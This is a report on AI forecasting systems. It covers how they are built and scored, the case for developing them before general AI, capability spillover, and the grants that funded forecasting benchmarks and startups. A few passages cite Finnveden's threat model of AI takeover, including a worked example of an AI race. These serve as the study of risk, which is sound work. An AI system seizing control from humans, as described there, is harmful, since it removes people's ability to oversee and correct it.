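# Developing AI forecasters ahead of general AI: funding, organizations and capability spillover

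## What is an AI forecaster, and what would it mean to develop one first?

An AI forecaster is a computer system that takes a question about a future event and returns a probability. Current ones run on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, and most search for news before they answer. Some funders and startups have tried to build good forecasters of world events before AI becomes generally powerful, hoping that better foresight would help people handle the changes that follow.

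One example of an AI forecaster's work comes from a tournament for AI systems that the forecasting website Metaculus ran in the second quarter of 2025. It included the question "Will WorldAtlas.com display the Gulf of America before July 1, 2025?" President Trump had ordered in January that the Gulf of Mexico take the new name, and it was unclear whether an online atlas would follow. Murphy (2026) ran a forecasting system on this question in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*. The system takes up to ten steps. At each step, a language model writes down a probability, the evidence for and against, and the points still open, then chooses an action such as searching the web or reading a page.

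One run started at 50%, before any evidence. The first search found that attempts to rename places usually fail, and the probability fell to 5%. The next step found that Trump had signed the order and that Google Maps had changed its label, and the probability rose to 65%. It stayed there through seven more steps, most of them inconclusive searches. In the last step, the model combined two details it already had, that WorldAtlas seemed to use fixed map images and that somebody would have to edit those by hand, and submitted 28%. The other four runs missed this point. The average of all five was 57%, and the correct answer was No.

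Murphy's test was an example of pastcasting, which means asking a model to forecast an event that is already over. The software tried to hide from the model everything published after the forecast date. Pastcasting gives quick results, but their reliability depends on how well the software hides that later information.

A forecasting question resolves when it is settled as yes, no or a specific answer, and the rules for settling it have to be in place before anyone forecasts. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a full example, the question of whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would achieve liftoff before May 1, 2023. The question came with a paragraph of background, a closing date of April 30, and a rule that it would resolve Yes if Starship left the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59pm Eastern Time that day.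 It resolved Yes on April 20. What the rocket did after leaving the pad didn't affect the answer. Much of the work in forecasting goes into wording questions this precisely, because forecasts on a vague question can't be scored.

### Judgmental forecasting

Both of these questions call for judgmental forecasting, which means putting probabilities on events that nobody can predict from a large structured dataset, such as elections, wars, laws and company decisions. Statistical forecasting relies on such datasets. A weather model uses dense measurements of the atmosphere, and a retailer's sales model uses years of weekly figures. Halawi and colleagues note that statistical methods do best when data are plentiful and the future resembles the past.

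*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from an AI group at the investment firm Bridgewater, illustrates the boundary with an example about property prices. A company that wants to know whether a building will gain value next year can fit a model to the prices of similar buildings. Then a newspaper reports that a nearby building's foundation is shifting and the building has begun to tilt. A person can tell which way this news pushes the price, but the price model has no input for this information.

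The events that matter most for policy often require judgmental forecasts. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, made the same distinction in its *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting projects. The funder separated judgmental forecasts from weather forecasting, supply-chain analysis and financial trading, and said they are typically used for new and untested technologies or events that have never occurred, such as nuclear war.

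Tests of AI forecasters cover both sides of this line. ForecastBench, a benchmark continually updated with new questions, contains both "market questions" from prediction platforms and "dataset questions" that a program generates from time series. A typical dataset question is whether a share price will be above today's level on a given date. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, considers the market questions the better test in some ways (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, 2026). A single headline score can therefore mix two rather different skills.

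### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score. For each question, take the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 for Yes and 0 for No, and square the gap between them. Then average over the N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who says 50% to everything gets 0.25. On the WorldAtlas question the run that ended at 28% scores about 0.08, and the five-run average of 57% scores 0.32, which is worse than the coin flip. (Some authors prefer the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), where higher is better and the coin flip gets 50.)

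The squaring has a purpose. Suppose that an event has a true chance q and the forecaster reports p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster does best by reporting an honest estimate. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. The second term doesn't depend on the forecast. If an event has a true chance of 30%, even an ideal forecaster gets an average score of 0.21, so part of every score reflects how uncertain the questions were.

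Accuracy in this sense differs from calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. The table below uses three real questions and two invented forecasters. The third question, from Halawi and colleagues, was whether Kevin McCarthy, who had recently lost the post of Speaker, would resign from the US House of Representatives by November 30, 2023.

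| Question | Outcome | Forecaster A | Squared gap | Forecaster B | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starship liftoff before May 1, 2023 | Yes (1) | 33% | 0.449 | 80% | 0.040 |
| WorldAtlas shows "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025 | No (0) | 33% | 0.109 | 20% | 0.040 |
| McCarthy resigns by November 30, 2023 | No (0) | 33% | 0.109 | 20% | 0.040 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.222** | | **0.040** |

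Three questions are too few to judge calibration, so suppose the same pattern held over 300 questions, of which 100 resolve Yes. A gives every event a 33% chance and a third of them happen, so A is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one event from another. B is badly calibrated, specifically underconfident, because the events B puts at 80% always happen and those B puts at 20% never do. B's error is still less than a fifth of A's, and all of it comes from poor calibration. Anyone who noticed the pattern could read B's 80% as 100% and B's 20% as 0%, and get a perfect score.

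Language models have shown B's fault. Alur and colleagues found that they hedge toward 50%, so a model may give 60% when the right answer is about 85%. A formula can correct this by moving the finished probabilities away from 50%, without any new knowledge of the world. Halawi and colleagues saw the same hedging in the McCarthy case. On the last day, with no resignation announced, the crowd on the forecasting platform had gone down to 1%, while their system gave 20%.

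A forecaster can also get a respectable score by habitually giving low probabilities. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) found that the models of that time tended to guess that most events would not happen, which is true of the events in many question sets. If four questions in five resolve No, a forecaster who answers 20% every time gets a Brier score of 0.16 without reading any of them.

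### Superforecasters as the yardstick

A Brier score means little until it can be compared with the scores, on the same questions, of groups whose ability people already have a sense of. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that a perfect record of predicting whether the sun will come up tomorrow impresses nobody.

The most demanding human benchmark in common use is superforecasters, the rare people who have forecast far more accurately than most participants in scored tournaments. Alur and colleagues, summarizing research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others, report that superforecasters consistently beat even the pooled forecasts of a crowd, which in turn often beat those of experts. Subject specialists are often poor forecasters in their own field, so a panel of professors would be a weaker benchmark. Forecasting skill in one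 domain does not always carry over to another, so a claim of "superforecaster level" applies only to the kinds of question tested.

Alur and colleagues list Brier scores on a set of 498 ForecastBench questions of 0.145 for the general public, 0.122 for OpenAI's o3 (a general model), 0.111 for superforecasters and 0.108 for their own system. The difference between the last two is well within chance. The human scores use the median forecast on each question, from an average of about eight superforecasters or 49 members of the public. Matching the superforecasters' score therefore means matching a small panel, which is usually harder than matching one of its members.

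Metaculus similarly compares the bots in its tournaments with a team of ten professional forecasters, who are chosen for their track records and whose answers are hidden from the bots. In spring 2026 the team finished ahead of the best bots, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute now thinks the leading systems have probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench.

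### Three kinds of AI forecaster

The simplest kind is a general model prompted for a forecast. Metaculus entered 65 such bots in its spring 2026 tournament, all with the same short prompt. The prompt contains the question, its background, the resolution criteria, today's date and a summary of recent news. Another service fetches the news, so even these bots get a little help. The model must write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario each for No and Yes, and then give a probability. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world changes slowly most of the time.

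A scaffolded forecaster surrounds the model with much more software, called a scaffold, which runs the model's searches, prompts, sub-tasks and averaging without changing the model itself. In the Bridgewater system, several copies of a model research the question independently, each choosing its next search based on what the last one found. A supervising copy then looks for points on which they disagree and runs further searches to settle them, and a formula corrects the final number for hedging. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking the scaffolded forecaster of a company named FutureSearch whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a probability of 7%, with 212 sources.

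Developers make a trained forecaster by changing the model itself. Halawi and colleagues had language models produce 73,632 forecasts, with reasoning, on questions that had already resolved. They kept the 13,253 that were more accurate than the human crowd's forecasts but not too different from them, and trained a version of GPT-4 on the 6,000 most recent. A more direct method is outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which the model makes forecasts and is rewarded according to how the events turned out.

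Halawi and colleagues' 2024 system combined a scaffold with training, and they measured what each part contributed by removing parts. Without news retrieval or training, the system scored 0.206 (lower is better), about the same as a general model answering from memory. Adding retrieval improved the score to 0.186, and adding training as well improved it to 0.179, so roughly three quarters of the gain came from retrieval. The crowd scored 0.149. The models are long obsolete, but holding the model fixed and adding one part at a time is still the cleanest way to see what specialization adds.

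This report uses "specialized forecaster" for any system that developers have built for forecasting by adding a scaffold, extra data or further training. All of these systems are based on a general model that someone else made, usually at far greater expense, and a forecasting company can often improve its accuracy by switching to a newer general model.

### What "first" means

Differential technological development means trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, and that for some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can affect the speed of development and, to some degree, the order. Bostrom therefore recommended "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate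 implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, sensors and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons. He considered developments neutral for security if they help offense and defense equally.

The forecasting plan adopts the part of this idea about speeding up protective technology. Here the protective technology is forecasting, which might help officials and company leaders avoid serious mistakes over AI, and the dangerous one is general AI. In 2002, Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies worth developing early, because it could help against other dangers. Supporters of developing forecasting first instead treat powerful AI as the event to prepare for.

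General models already exist, and every current AI forecaster is built on one. Developing a forecaster "first" therefore has to mean that forecasting becomes useful, and people use it, at an earlier stage of general capability than would otherwise happen. General capability is a model's broad ability across tasks such as coding, mathematics and research. If work on forecasters advances forecasting and general capability together, both come sooner but in the same order.

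For the plan to work, three separate claims have to hold.

**Developers can improve forecasting on its own.** For this to be true, a scaffold or forecasting-specific training must produce clearly better forecasts from the same underlying model. The experiment by Halawi and colleagues supports this for 2024, but it doesn't show how much of the gain is specific to forecasting, since searching the news well helps with many tasks.

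**The improvement has to last.** A specialized system that beats today's general models may lose to next year's. Coefficient Giving wrote that general models might reach superforecaster level before 2030 without any special tuning. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites an estimate by Metaculus that forecasting scaffolds are worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models, though some people in the field consider this too low. A nine-month lead could matter a good deal if the important decisions fall within it, but very little if institutions need two years to adopt a new tool.

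**The work does not speed up general AI by much.** Capability spillover is the amount by which work meant to improve forecasting also advances general capability. Coefficient Giving said it had seriously considered the risk that forecasting projects could generate useful training data or give developers another benchmark to optimize for. It judged the net effect more likely to be positive, because the sums were modest and the projects aimed at uses of AI rather than fundamental improvements to models. These reasons may be good, but the funder gave no measurement of the effect. The risk also depends on the other two claims. If good forecasting is mostly good general reasoning, then general models will tend to catch up with specialized ones, and a training method that improves forecasting is more likely to be worth using for other tasks.

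## Why would anyone want forecasting to arrive before general AI?

People who want good AI forecasters early usually believe that the worst outcomes of advanced AI would be mistakes, and that people would avoid most of them if they foresaw them. Lukas Finnveden made this case at length in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay for the research organization Forethought. "Epistemics" here means how people and institutions find things out and decide what to believe, which includes forecasting, research, policy analysis and fact-checking.

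### Avoidable errors

Finnveden has in mind AI that could do almost all the economically useful tasks that people do. It would take over much of the work of discovering facts and making forecasts, and change how that work is done. Copies of a program cost very little, so people could delegate far more questions than they now give to human analysts. Researchers could also control exactly what an AI has read and run repeatable experiments on which ways of reasoning lead to correct answers. They can't do this with human experts, who can't forget events they already know about.

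Finnveden thinks that most of the risk of an AI takeover, where AI systems seize control from humans, comes from "unforced errors". The vast majority of powerful people don't want a takeover, but he thinks many of them underestimate how likely it is. If he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the danger, he would more than halve his probability of a takeover. He applies the same reasoning to human extinction, since very few people want it and the others could probably stop them.

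The "more than half" figure is one person's judgment, and some catastrophes don't fit the pattern. In a footnote, Finnveden describes an AI race in which each side thinks the gap between winning and losing about equals the gap between losing and a takeover. Suppose a country values a takeover at 0, a rival's victory at 1 and its own victory at 2. If it races, AI takes over with added probability t, and otherwise the country has an even chance of winning. Racing is worth 1.5 × (1 − t) and standing aside is worth 1, so the country does better by racing if t is below one third, even if it knows t exactly. If its own victory is worth only 1.1, the limit drops to about 5%.

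Finnveden is fairly optimistic that countries would stop such a race if everyone involved put the chance of takeover at 20% or more. In the first version of the example, a 20% risk wouldn't make either country drop out on its own, but an agreement would leave both better off, because each would keep its even chance of winning without the added risk. A good forecast could therefore help end the race, but only if both countries believed it and could hold each other to a deal.

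### Why early choices might last

If good forecasting will come anyway, its supporters have to explain why it matters who works on it now. Finnveden considers this part of his argument less solid. He thinks people's beliefs are much worse today than they could be because political and personal incentives distort them, and that better technology won't remove those incentives. People often choose the truth when the choice is clear, but bad methods also tend to persist because someone who uses them has trouble telling which new ones are better.

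People may also be more willing to adopt a method before they know what it will tell them, because they expect it to confirm their beliefs. Once they learn that it won't, they may oppose it. This is a plausible guess about psychology. If it is right, governments should start using AI forecasts before the forecasts become politically awkward, even if the early systems are mediocre.

AI companies face a similar choice. Finnveden imagines that they could either work steadily on forecasting and strategic analysis and share the results with other institutions, or use their systems almost entirely for technical research. He doubts that the second choice would permanently prevent AI forecasting, since developers could easily use a sufficiently capable general model for it. But it would delay forecasting at a time when mistakes are especially harmful.

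*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought, estimates how much sooner key AI applications, such as forecasting tools, could arrive with deliberate support. The gain might be a few weeks or months for the most commercially attractive applications and many months or even years for neglected ones, though Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt find a gain of decades hard to imagine. They argue that even a small gain could matter during very rapid progress, if it means a protective capability arrives before the danger it is meant to address.

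In a 2026 essay on AI's good and bad effects on what people believe, Forethought added two feedback loops specific to AI. Developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so errors can carry over. Early systems shape users' expectations, which affect what companies can sell later. Forethought also describes two opposing forces. Distorting a society's beliefs has always taken many willing helpers, and people learn to recognize new tricks. Forethought expects AI to weaken both by replacing the helpers and changing faster than people can adapt.

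These loops are probably weaker for forecasting than for political commentary, because users can check forecasts against what happened. A ministry can compare two systems on last quarter's questions and switch to the better one. The habits people form in using forecasts seem more likely to last than errors in the forecasts. An institution that has worked with AI forecasts for three years will know which questions to ask and how far to rely on the answers.

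### Understanding and building

Finnveden suspects, without being confident, that it would be good for AI's ability to understand and predict the world to get ahead of its ability to create new technologies. He calls the first ability "understanding", which includes forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, and the second "building", which includes coding, biological research, robotics and research on AI. New technologies can cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands, and better understanding could reduce both risks. To get this benefit from early forecasting, developers would have to be able to advance it separately from other AI capabilities.

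He gives four reasons for thinking the two can advance separately, and says in a footnote that the first two matter most.

People building a technology usually find out quickly whether it works, as when a programmer runs code. Good feedback lets them try many ideas until one works, or train a neural network without understanding how it solves the problem. When feedback is poor or missing, people need reasoning they can trust before they see the result.

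This describes philosophy and long-range strategy well, but short-range forecasting much less well. Developers can score thousands of forecasts at once through pastcasting. Finnveden expects short-range forecasters to learn from huge numbers of questions about the next day's news, with AI systems writing, answering and resolving them. For questions one to twelve months ahead, he expects developers to have enough data to learn which styles of reasoning work, but not enough to train hard-to-explain intuitions. Beyond a year, he expects no real outcomes to train on, so developers would need human feedback, informed by what worked at shorter range. A forecast of an AI takeover belongs in this last group, so the forecasts that matter most to his argument will be the hardest to train for and check.

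Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, raised a related problem in a comment on *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2026 essay about AI advisers. Today's models need far more data than humans do, and they excel where data or feedback is plentiful. Good judgment where data is scarce might require models that learn from as few examples as people do, and such models would be much more capable at everything. Ben, the essay's main author, replied that developers could instead collect data and feedback on good reasoning about vague questions, or build extensive scaffolds. He had no ready examples of the first. Either approach might let judgment improve separately from general capability, but Dai's worry still applies to systems that have to learn from very few cases.

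Engineers can often use accurate equations for what they are building to test a design cheaply, but nobody has such equations for predicting whether a parliament will pass a law. Forecasting such events therefore uses different methods from much of engineering.

Understanding and building differ less in AI research, the kind of building that matters most here. A reader of Forethought's 2026 essay *AI for AI for Epistemics* objected that good research consists largely of working out what the problem is, what people already know and what follows from it, so an AI that became better at this in general would also be a better AI researcher. The same reader doubted that gains in understanding would produce equal gains in AI research. Someone who understands a research field well still has to write code and run experiments, and someone who forecasts elections well may know nothing about training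 models. But the overlap is large enough that "understanding" can't be treated as harmless by definition.

Technologies tend to be modular, with specialized parts, while understanding events means combining messy information from many fields. A tool can design antennas without any information about politics, but forecasting whether a country will restrict chip exports can require information about its elections, its trade law and the finances of three companies.

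Forecasting differs from antenna design in that it combines information from many fields, but this seems to count against developing it separately, because that ability is close to what people mean by general capability. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, reports that the biggest difference between stronger and weaker bots in Metaculus's first four quarterly tournaments was whether they used one of the most advanced models of the time. Forecasting may therefore depend heavily on general models.

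People disagree more about whether a policy will work than about whether a bridge will stand, so anyone trying to understand policy has to correct for political bias. Better ways to correct for it would help a forecaster but do very little for a programmer, so this is the best example of improvement without much spillover. AI companies may also need these methods. Ben warns that developers will have an incentive to train away any concerns their models express about AI development. It is unclear how much accuracy a forecaster could gain this way, since a scoring rule already penalizes biased forecasts on questions that resolve.

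Another reader of Forethought's essay looked to history for evidence on whether the two abilities rise together. The reader thought philosophical and technological competence had often appeared in the same societies, as in England, which developed analytic philosophy and began the Industrial Revolution. But the reader considered China today competitive in technology without a comparable philosophical tradition. These comparisons are loose, and philosophy is a poor stand-in for forecasting. The reader also noted that AI abilities are more uneven than human ones, which would make it easier for one to advance without the other.

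Finnveden claims only that the four differences "may lead to some opportunities" to advance understanding first. These differences make this plausible, mainly for methods of handling bias and sparse evidence. For the short-range forecasting that current systems do, the first reason hardly applies, and the third suggests that developers will depend on general models.

### Direct and indirect routes

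An AI forecaster could help directly, when somebody makes a better decision because of a forecast. It could also help indirectly, if seeing one work convinces AI companies and governments that much stronger ones are coming, and they prepare.

A member of the startup FutureSearch gives examples of the direct route in *The Near-Term Potential of AI Forecasting for Public Epistemics*. An AI company may plan to race ahead of its rivals to stop them from mishandling a superintelligent system. If it had good information on how the last stages of that race would go, it could drop the plan or pursue it with more confidence. Forecasts could also help people judge whether AI that helps them think wisely about the long term will arrive before AI that changes the world irreversibly. If it will, they can put off some decisions until they have its help.

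Neither question resembles the ones in most forecasting tournaments. The author says answering either would take something closer to a research project than a few hours' work, and thinks this is true of valuable questions in general. The author also wants such forecasts to be public, because leaders may not look for information that undermines a plan they have staked their reputations on, and a prominent public forecast is harder to avoid.

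The indirect route requires less of the technology, because a demonstration can succeed even if its methods are useless for later models or the organization behind it loses out to a large AI company. Finnveden hopes that demonstrations would prompt more investment, better tests of AI judgment and stronger demands that AI companies be open. They would also start a track record that people could later use to decide how much to trust a system. He especially wants to impress frontier AI companies and governments, because he expects them to have the best access to advanced models and to make the decisions he cares most about.

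He is only "somewhat" in favor of relying on this route. Officials and executives may judge AI by how clever it seems in conversation or how fast it is changing the economy, in which case a forecasting score would add little. The route also depends on how people respond to a strong forecaster. A company might start using it for strategy, or might conclude that AI is progressing well and invest more in general models.

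### What cheap forecasting would allow

Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, described a wider set of uses in 2024. He argues that people who can forecast much better will make fewer foreseeable mistakes. Before starting a relationship with a chatbot, someone could learn that it was likely to harm them, and voters could learn that a candidate was likely to govern badly. He also expects organizations with better judgment to coordinate better, which could mean fewer wars and less military spending.

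He thinks much of the benefit would come from forecasts that nobody reads. Once forecasts are cheap to produce, software can request them constantly to assess an unusual insurance claim, estimate a project's cost, or choose an AI model for a task. A program could make these forecasts on demand, without the tournaments and prizes used to motivate people.

Gooen also expects better forecasting to produce more innovation. Investors could drop bad projects sooner and take more chances on unusual ones that look promising. This is attractive in most industries, but awkward for anyone who wants people to understand new technologies before building them. Forecasts that help people identify dangerous technologies would also help developers choose which technologies to pursue.

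One of Gooen's readers doubted that forecasts would help much with the hardest decisions. In their example, the United States has failed for two decades to get a foreign government to sign an agreement, and a forecast gives it a 10% chance within a year. A new ambassador then meets every member of parliament, which nobody has tried, and the government signs. The 10% might have been a fair estimate, but somebody still had to think of the meetings. Gooen replied that AI could automate a lot of ordinary strategic work even if some human inventions remained hard to match. A forecaster could then compare the options by making conditional forecasts of what would happen under each.

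### When AI builds the forecasters

All these arguments assume that people will do most of the work. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought asked what happens when AI systems do much of it. Forethought argued that the quality of the underlying models had been the main limit on such tools two years earlier, but that by 2026 developers could build many useful ones with existing models and hadn't put in the effort. As AI takes over more research and programming, anyone with enough computing power will be able to supply that effort quickly.

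Forethought expects three other limits to matter more after that. The first is computing power, which favors rich organizations. The second is whether people use and trust the right tools. The third is ground truth, a way to check whether an answer is correct. Automated developers can't reliably improve a tool if they can't tell when it has improved.

Forecasting does well on this list. Outcomes provide the ground truth, except for very long-range questions. Forethought thinks investors are probably already interested and a good public track record will help build trust. It suggests the most useful work now may be on data, such as training language models only on text written up to a fixed date, which would make pastcasting more reliable.

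This weakens the case for building forecasting software by hand, because AI may soon reproduce it easily. The case is stronger for work that takes calendar time, such as recording how good analysts reason or getting an institution used to forecasts. Forethought still recommends serious investment before the tools become trivial to build, because the order in which capabilities arrive may matter a great deal when progress is fast. Waiting for AI to build the forecaster is also a problem for anyone who wants understanding to come first. An AI that can design and program a strong forecaster is already good at building, so some of the technologies that the forecasts were supposed to warn about may have arrived by then.

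### Forecasts for builders and bad actors

Better predictions are useful to almost anyone with a goal, including AI companies. Gooen considered whether these companies would use better forecasts only to speed up their research. He thinks this is unlikely, because they would have to become wiser about making AI without becoming much wiser about making it safe, even when safety would benefit them. He also argues that other groups with the power to restrain them would be better informed. His argument is reasonable if everybody gets similar tools at about the same time, but much weaker if AI companies keep the best ones for themselves.

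He expects some harm from authoritarian governments, which could use forecasts to control their populations, and from companies that can predict their customers better than the customers can predict themselves. He guesses that the benefits, such as better government in democracies, would be larger. Forethought is more worried about unequal access, since the organizations with the most computing power may also have the strongest reasons to mislead people. Finnveden would respond by quickly getting good tools to several parties that can check one another, including AI companies, governments and opposition parties.

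Work on AI forecasters could also bring general AI closer. In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Forethought accepts that some protective applications could have this drawback, and would weigh it against the benefit of having the application sooner.

### The disappointing record of human forecasting

Governments and companies could already have made much more use of forecasting without any AI. Coefficient Giving says that quantitative forecasting has transformed finance and sports, while major decisions in national security and public health often still rest on intuition or vague judgment. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, written by someone who was the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year, argues that forecasting hasn't proved very useful despite years of charitable funding. A commenter on *New Open Philanthropy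 Grantmaking Program*, Coefficient Giving's announcement of its forecasting work, was similarly underwhelmed by how useful the platforms it had supported were to important decision-makers, but allowed that they might have had some influence in private.

Finnveden thinks forecasting practices spread slowly because they help, but not enough for an outsider who uses them to beat an experienced professional who doesn't, so professions have to change their own habits. He expects adoption to be easier with AI because AI developers already measure performance with numbers and won't need persuading to score forecasts. He also expects AI to eventually have so many other advantages over human experts that institutions will have strong reasons to switch.

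The FutureSearch author puts more weight on labor and incentives. Hard questions take a lot of work, and most forecasting sites rely on volunteers. Prediction markets can pay, but they mostly offer questions that attract bets. Competing forecasters also have little reason to explain themselves, so decision-makers get a number without the reasoning behind it. AI labor is cheap, works on whatever question it is given, and can show its sources and reasoning. *Bottlenecks to More Impactful Crowd Forecasting* also describes a problem with the supply of forecasts, based on meetings with decision-makers who wanted forecasts but didn't get useful ones.

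AI should help a great deal if officials lacked good forecasts, but less if they had usable forecasts and preferred not to act on them. A minister who ignores a panel of superforecasters because its answer is inconvenient can ignore a program for the same reason. Finnveden's point about numerical scoring applies to the people who build AI, but hardly to the minister. His second point, that users will eventually lose out if they do without AI, is more persuasive for companies with competitors than for government departments, which can go on making poor decisions for a long time.

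## Who has paid for AI forecasting, and what did the money buy?

Open Philanthropy made at least five grants for AI forecasting in 2024 and 2025, worth $2.2 million in total. The money paid for tests of how well AI models forecast, research on producing more forecasting questions, and an attempt by one company, Mantic, to build a better forecaster. Mantic has since raised $29 million from private investors.

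### The first five grants

| Award date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | FutureSearch | $606,600 | A free public benchmark of how well language models forecast geopolitical events | Call for tests of AI agents |
| About 2024 | Metaculus | $532,400 | Tournaments comparing language models with people | Call for tests of AI agents |
| About 2024 | Forecasting Research Institute | $100,000 | A forecasting benchmark, with Jacob Steinhardt's lab | Call for tests of AI agents |
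| September 2024 | Mantic | $610,000 | Research to improve language models' forecasts and apply them to AI governance | Forecasting |
| May 2025 | FutureSearch | $356,000 | Research on writing forecasting questions automatically | Forecasting |

The two dates marked "about" are estimates based on when the work appeared. Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, gives the March 2024 date in its *FutureSearch* entry. The May 2025 date comes from a secondary source, Longterm Wiki's *FutureSearch — Forecasting Question Automation*, but Open Philanthropy's grants database lists the same amount.

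Three of the grants came from Open Philanthropy's call for projects that test AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps) on "consequential real-world tasks". The call was part of its work on risks from advanced AI. A funder worried about those risks has reason to find out how well models can predict world events, even if nobody uses the predictions. So more than half the money, about $1.24 million, went to measuring AI forecasters. The other two grants came from a separate forecasting program, which Open Philanthropy announced in February 2024 in *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*.

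The smallest grant, $100,000 from Open Philanthropy, has the clearest result, a benchmark. The money was for the Forecasting Research Institute to work with Steinhardt's group at Berkeley, which had built the forecaster described in Halawi et al. (2024). *ForecastBench* (Karger et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark with a set of 1,000 questions, and its team included researchers from the institute and Berkeley. The grant probably covered only part of the cost, since the institute also had much larger grants for general support.

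Metaculus began its tournaments for AI systems in 2024. According to Longterm Wiki, they include a main series, with about 300 to 400 questions per season, and a smaller contest every two weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic provide free use of their models. Open Philanthropy had paid for a regular public comparison of bots with professional forecasters, and the tournaments have provided one.

The results of the FutureSearch grants are harder to trace. The company later built Bench to the Future, a pastcasting benchmark, which fits the purpose of the first grant. The second grant dealt with a practical problem. Training and testing forecasters both require a great many questions, and even professionally written ones sometimes end in a dispute or have to be canceled. Open Philanthropy considered this problem a key bottleneck to wider use of forecasting tools and said the results would be free to the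 public. In January 2026, FutureSearch researchers described a system that writes and resolves questions automatically.

The Mantic grant comes closest to the plan of developing forecasting first. According to Open Philanthropy's *Mantic — AI Forecasting Research*, the grant was meant to make language models forecast better and to use the results in AI governance. Toby Shevlane and Ben Day had founded the company that year. CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) reports that Shevlane had the idea while working at Google DeepMind, where he needed help predicting events relevant to AI.

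### Larger sums for human forecasting

The $2.2 million does not include a 2024 grant of $2.75 million from Open Philanthropy to Metaculus for its general platform, where people post forecasts on world events. Open Philanthropy hoped the grant would improve forecasts on subjects such as AI and pandemics, and so improve decisions by organizations working on them. Its database lists three grants for the Metaculus platform, totaling $11.25 million, of which this was the latest.

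Other large grants also went mainly to forecasting by people. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* describes two grants from February 2025, worth $10.08 million over three years, for research on forecasting methods and on making forecasts more relevant to policy. The RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, received $3.4 million for a forecasting platform. These grants and the Metaculus platform grants total $24.7 million, about eleven times the total for the five AI grants.

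This division is approximate. Josh Rosenberg, who heads the Forecasting Research Institute, says most of its funding has gone either to projects in which people forecast AI or to automating forecasting research, including ForecastBench. Some of the $10.08 million has therefore probably paid for work on AI forecasters. Metaculus's platform also produces resolved questions that developers can use for training and testing. Conversely, grants with "AI forecasting" in the title sometimes pay for people to make forecasts about AI. For example, the institute received $150,000 for an "AI Forecasting Project" that brought together forecasters who disagreed about the technology.

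### The 2025–26 call for proposals

In December 2025, Coefficient Giving announced a call for proposals titled "AI for Forecasting and Sound Reasoning". It planned to spend $8 million to $10 million, around four times the total of the five earlier grants. A typical project would receive between $100,000 and $1 million and last six months to two years. Companies could apply, but Coefficient Giving preferred nonprofits and held companies to a higher standard.

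In the forecasting half of the call, Coefficient Giving wanted systems that return a probability and tools that write scenarios for planners. It also wanted tools that build explicit models for a forecast, such as a small program that estimates a quantity from its causes. Other tools would generate questions, explain the reasoning behind a forecast, or break a vague question into parts that someone can score. For example, if an official asked about the overall effect of a new policy, the tool would turn the question into several measurable outcomes with dates.

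Coefficient Giving judged forecasts on relevance as well as accuracy. If a candidate's chance of winning an important election rises from 45% to 60%, most people have no reason to do anything differently. A forecast of emissions with and without a carbon tax is more relevant because it can help someone decide whether to support the tax. Coefficient Giving was open to new tests of relevance, but wanted a strong case for any new test of accuracy because ForecastBench, Bench to the Future and the Metaculus tournaments already existed.

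The other half of the call covered sound reasoning. It included research on whether a model changes its answer when someone rewords the question, or agrees with users to please them. It also included tools such as fact-checkers that trace a claim to its original source. One proposed tool would read a debate and suggest bets the two sides could make. Coefficient Giving was more confident in its plans for forecasting and expected to fund more projects there.

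Coefficient Giving wanted to pay for things that AI companies might not provide by default. It expected those companies to keep improving search, reasoning and the use of other software for commercial reasons. It also expected general models to become very good at forecasting on their own, so its aim fits tools for choosing and explaining questions better than it fits more accurate forecasters. It tried to design the call so that the projects would be unlikely to speed up AI in general.

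Applications closed on February 6, 2026. On February 25, Coefficient Giving announced it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, whose team ran the call. It said it would continue to review the proposals but expected to fund fewer than planned. It hasn't named any winners on the call's page or given a final total, so it is unclear how much of the $8 million to $10 million it awarded.

The fund became inactive on March 30. Coefficient Giving says it continues to make key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. It gives no reason for the closure in either notice. The closure may affect how the funder compares forecasting proposals more than whether it considers them, because forecasting projects no longer have their own budget and must compete with other AI work for the same money.

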